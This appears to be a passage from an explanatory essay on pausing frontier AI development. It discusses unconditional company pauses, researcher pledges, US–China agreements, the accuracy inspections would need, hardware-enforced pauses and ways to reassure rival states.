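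An unconditional pause is also better evidence that a developer is careful than a conditional promise to pause. A careless developer that expects the condition to fail can sign the promise without expecting to lose any time, whereas actually pausing would delay its work.

Irving's own plan still requires judgement, because after some months the company that paused has to decide from the same ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have followed. The main difference is that while managers are unsure, a company under the conditional promise is still training, whereas one under Irving's plan has already stopped. Letting the company define its own pause is another problem, because the definition that disrupts its work least may be hard for a rival to check or copy. Irving expects the company to work with others to improve the definition over time.

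The companies' actions in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic delayed its training run and OpenAI stopped its strongest models without waiting for a rival to do the same. But these pauses lasted only weeks. The longer a pause lasts, the more a company loses if others keep going, so an unconditional pause may be easier to carry out only while it is short.

Researchers could act without waiting for their employers. Under a May 2026 proposal, they would sign an assurance contract, pledging to stop work on more powerful models if enough others signed too. Few people would resign alone, because one resignation hardly slows a large company. An escrow like the one used for harassment complaints could keep the names secret until enough people had signed, which would protect the signers from their employers.

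The pledge would need the right threshold. If most signers worked for one company, the pledge would stop only the company whose staff worried most, which is what Alexander fears. It could instead require, say, a third of the senior researchers at each leading company, but the most reckless company could then block it by hiring people who wouldn't sign. The pledge would also be hard to enforce, since signers could change their minds once it took effect and companies could hire replacements. Many employees have signed a request for better tools, but agreeing to give up their work is a much bigger commitment.

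### What the United States and China have agreed

Even if all the American companies paused together, they would still have to consider China. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so requires an international agreement. He would apply Irving's plan to countries. American companies would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed, and then slowly.

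The US and Chinese governments have both confirmed very few points of agreement. After a summit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

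The two accounts share only the general aim of keeping AI under control, so each government can decide for itself what that requires. A hotline can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show either side whether the other is secretly training a more powerful model.

### How good the checks must be

Imperfect verification can make a pause possible. In the race with a 15 percent risk, a government has to be 63 percent sure that its rival is holding back. If it starts out 50 percent sure, inspectors who would catch a secret project 41 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm are just good enough, because a clean inspection raises its confidence to 63 percent. A government that starts out only 30 percent sure needs inspectors who would catch a secret project about 75 percent of the time. Distrustful governments therefore need better inspectors, but are probably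 also less willing to admit them.

In an October 2026 report, the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, examines whether a pause could be checked. The group considers world leaders who would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would find out about cheating reasonably soon. These are the preferences of players in an assurance game. The group concludes that such leaders could maintain a pause for at least ten years.

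*Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how a pause could be enforced through hardware. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train advanced models and gradually withdraw most or all of those already in use. Factories would make chips that can only run approved models, built so that they would be of no practical use for training a new frontier model, even if someone stole them. Governments would know which companies to monitor, because only a few can supply the essential parts of the chip industry and a country would find it extraordinarily hard to build a separate one.

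The plan relies on the scale of frontier training, because inspectors have almost no hope of finding one person who trains a small model on a single computer. The group estimates that a cheater would need a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity for months or years to advance the frontier, which would mean hiding hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips.

The group acknowledges that a breakthrough in training methods could upset this estimate. Steady progress might also upset it. Suppose that a new frontier model needs a tenth of the world's current computing capacity for a year, and that a country has hidden one percent of the world's capacity. With today's methods, the country would need ten years to train the model. If better methods doubled what each chip could achieve every year, it would need only about three. Approved models running on the permitted chips could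 help to find such methods, so a lasting pause might have to restrict research as well as hardware.

The early years would be the most dangerous, because the old training chips would still exist. A country that gave up its chips on schedule while another country hid some of its own would be worse off than if it had never joined. Governments could reduce this danger by withdrawing chips in small, matched steps, but they would first need to agree on how many each has.

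The group's assumption that leaders are willing to pause matters even more. Inspections won't persuade a government to join if it would keep racing even after its rival stopped. They could only show the others that it was cheating.

### Reassuring a rival that fears losing

A country may also race because it fears what the winner would do to it. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals who expect it to build powerful AI first. They doubt that AI will give any country lasting dominance, but a rival that believes it will might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining that dominance. To lower that risk, the United States could credibly commit not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

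Such a commitment could also make a pause easier to reach. The figure of 63 percent applies if losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. If a country came to believe that losing would do it no harm, apart from the risk of catastrophe, it would need to be only 46 percent sure that its rival would pause, so pausing would be risk-dominant.

Patell and Guest show why a promise alone would hardly achieve this. The United States would make the promise now, while other countries can still resist, but would have to keep it after AI had made those countries much weaker. An aggressive government could therefore behave peacefully until it had the advantage and then break its word, as Kydd's aggressors do when the first gesture is too small. Damage to the country's reputation might not deter such a government, since American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival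 when doing so benefits the United States. The promise would also have to survive changes of government and changes in what leaders want once they have so much power.

They see more hope in "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make such an attack difficult or impossible, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Reassurance also becomes more feasible if the rival is unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would use it to destroy other countries. The United States then only has to make the rival confident enough in its restraint that war looks worse than waiting, and doesn't have to prove that the restraint will always hold.
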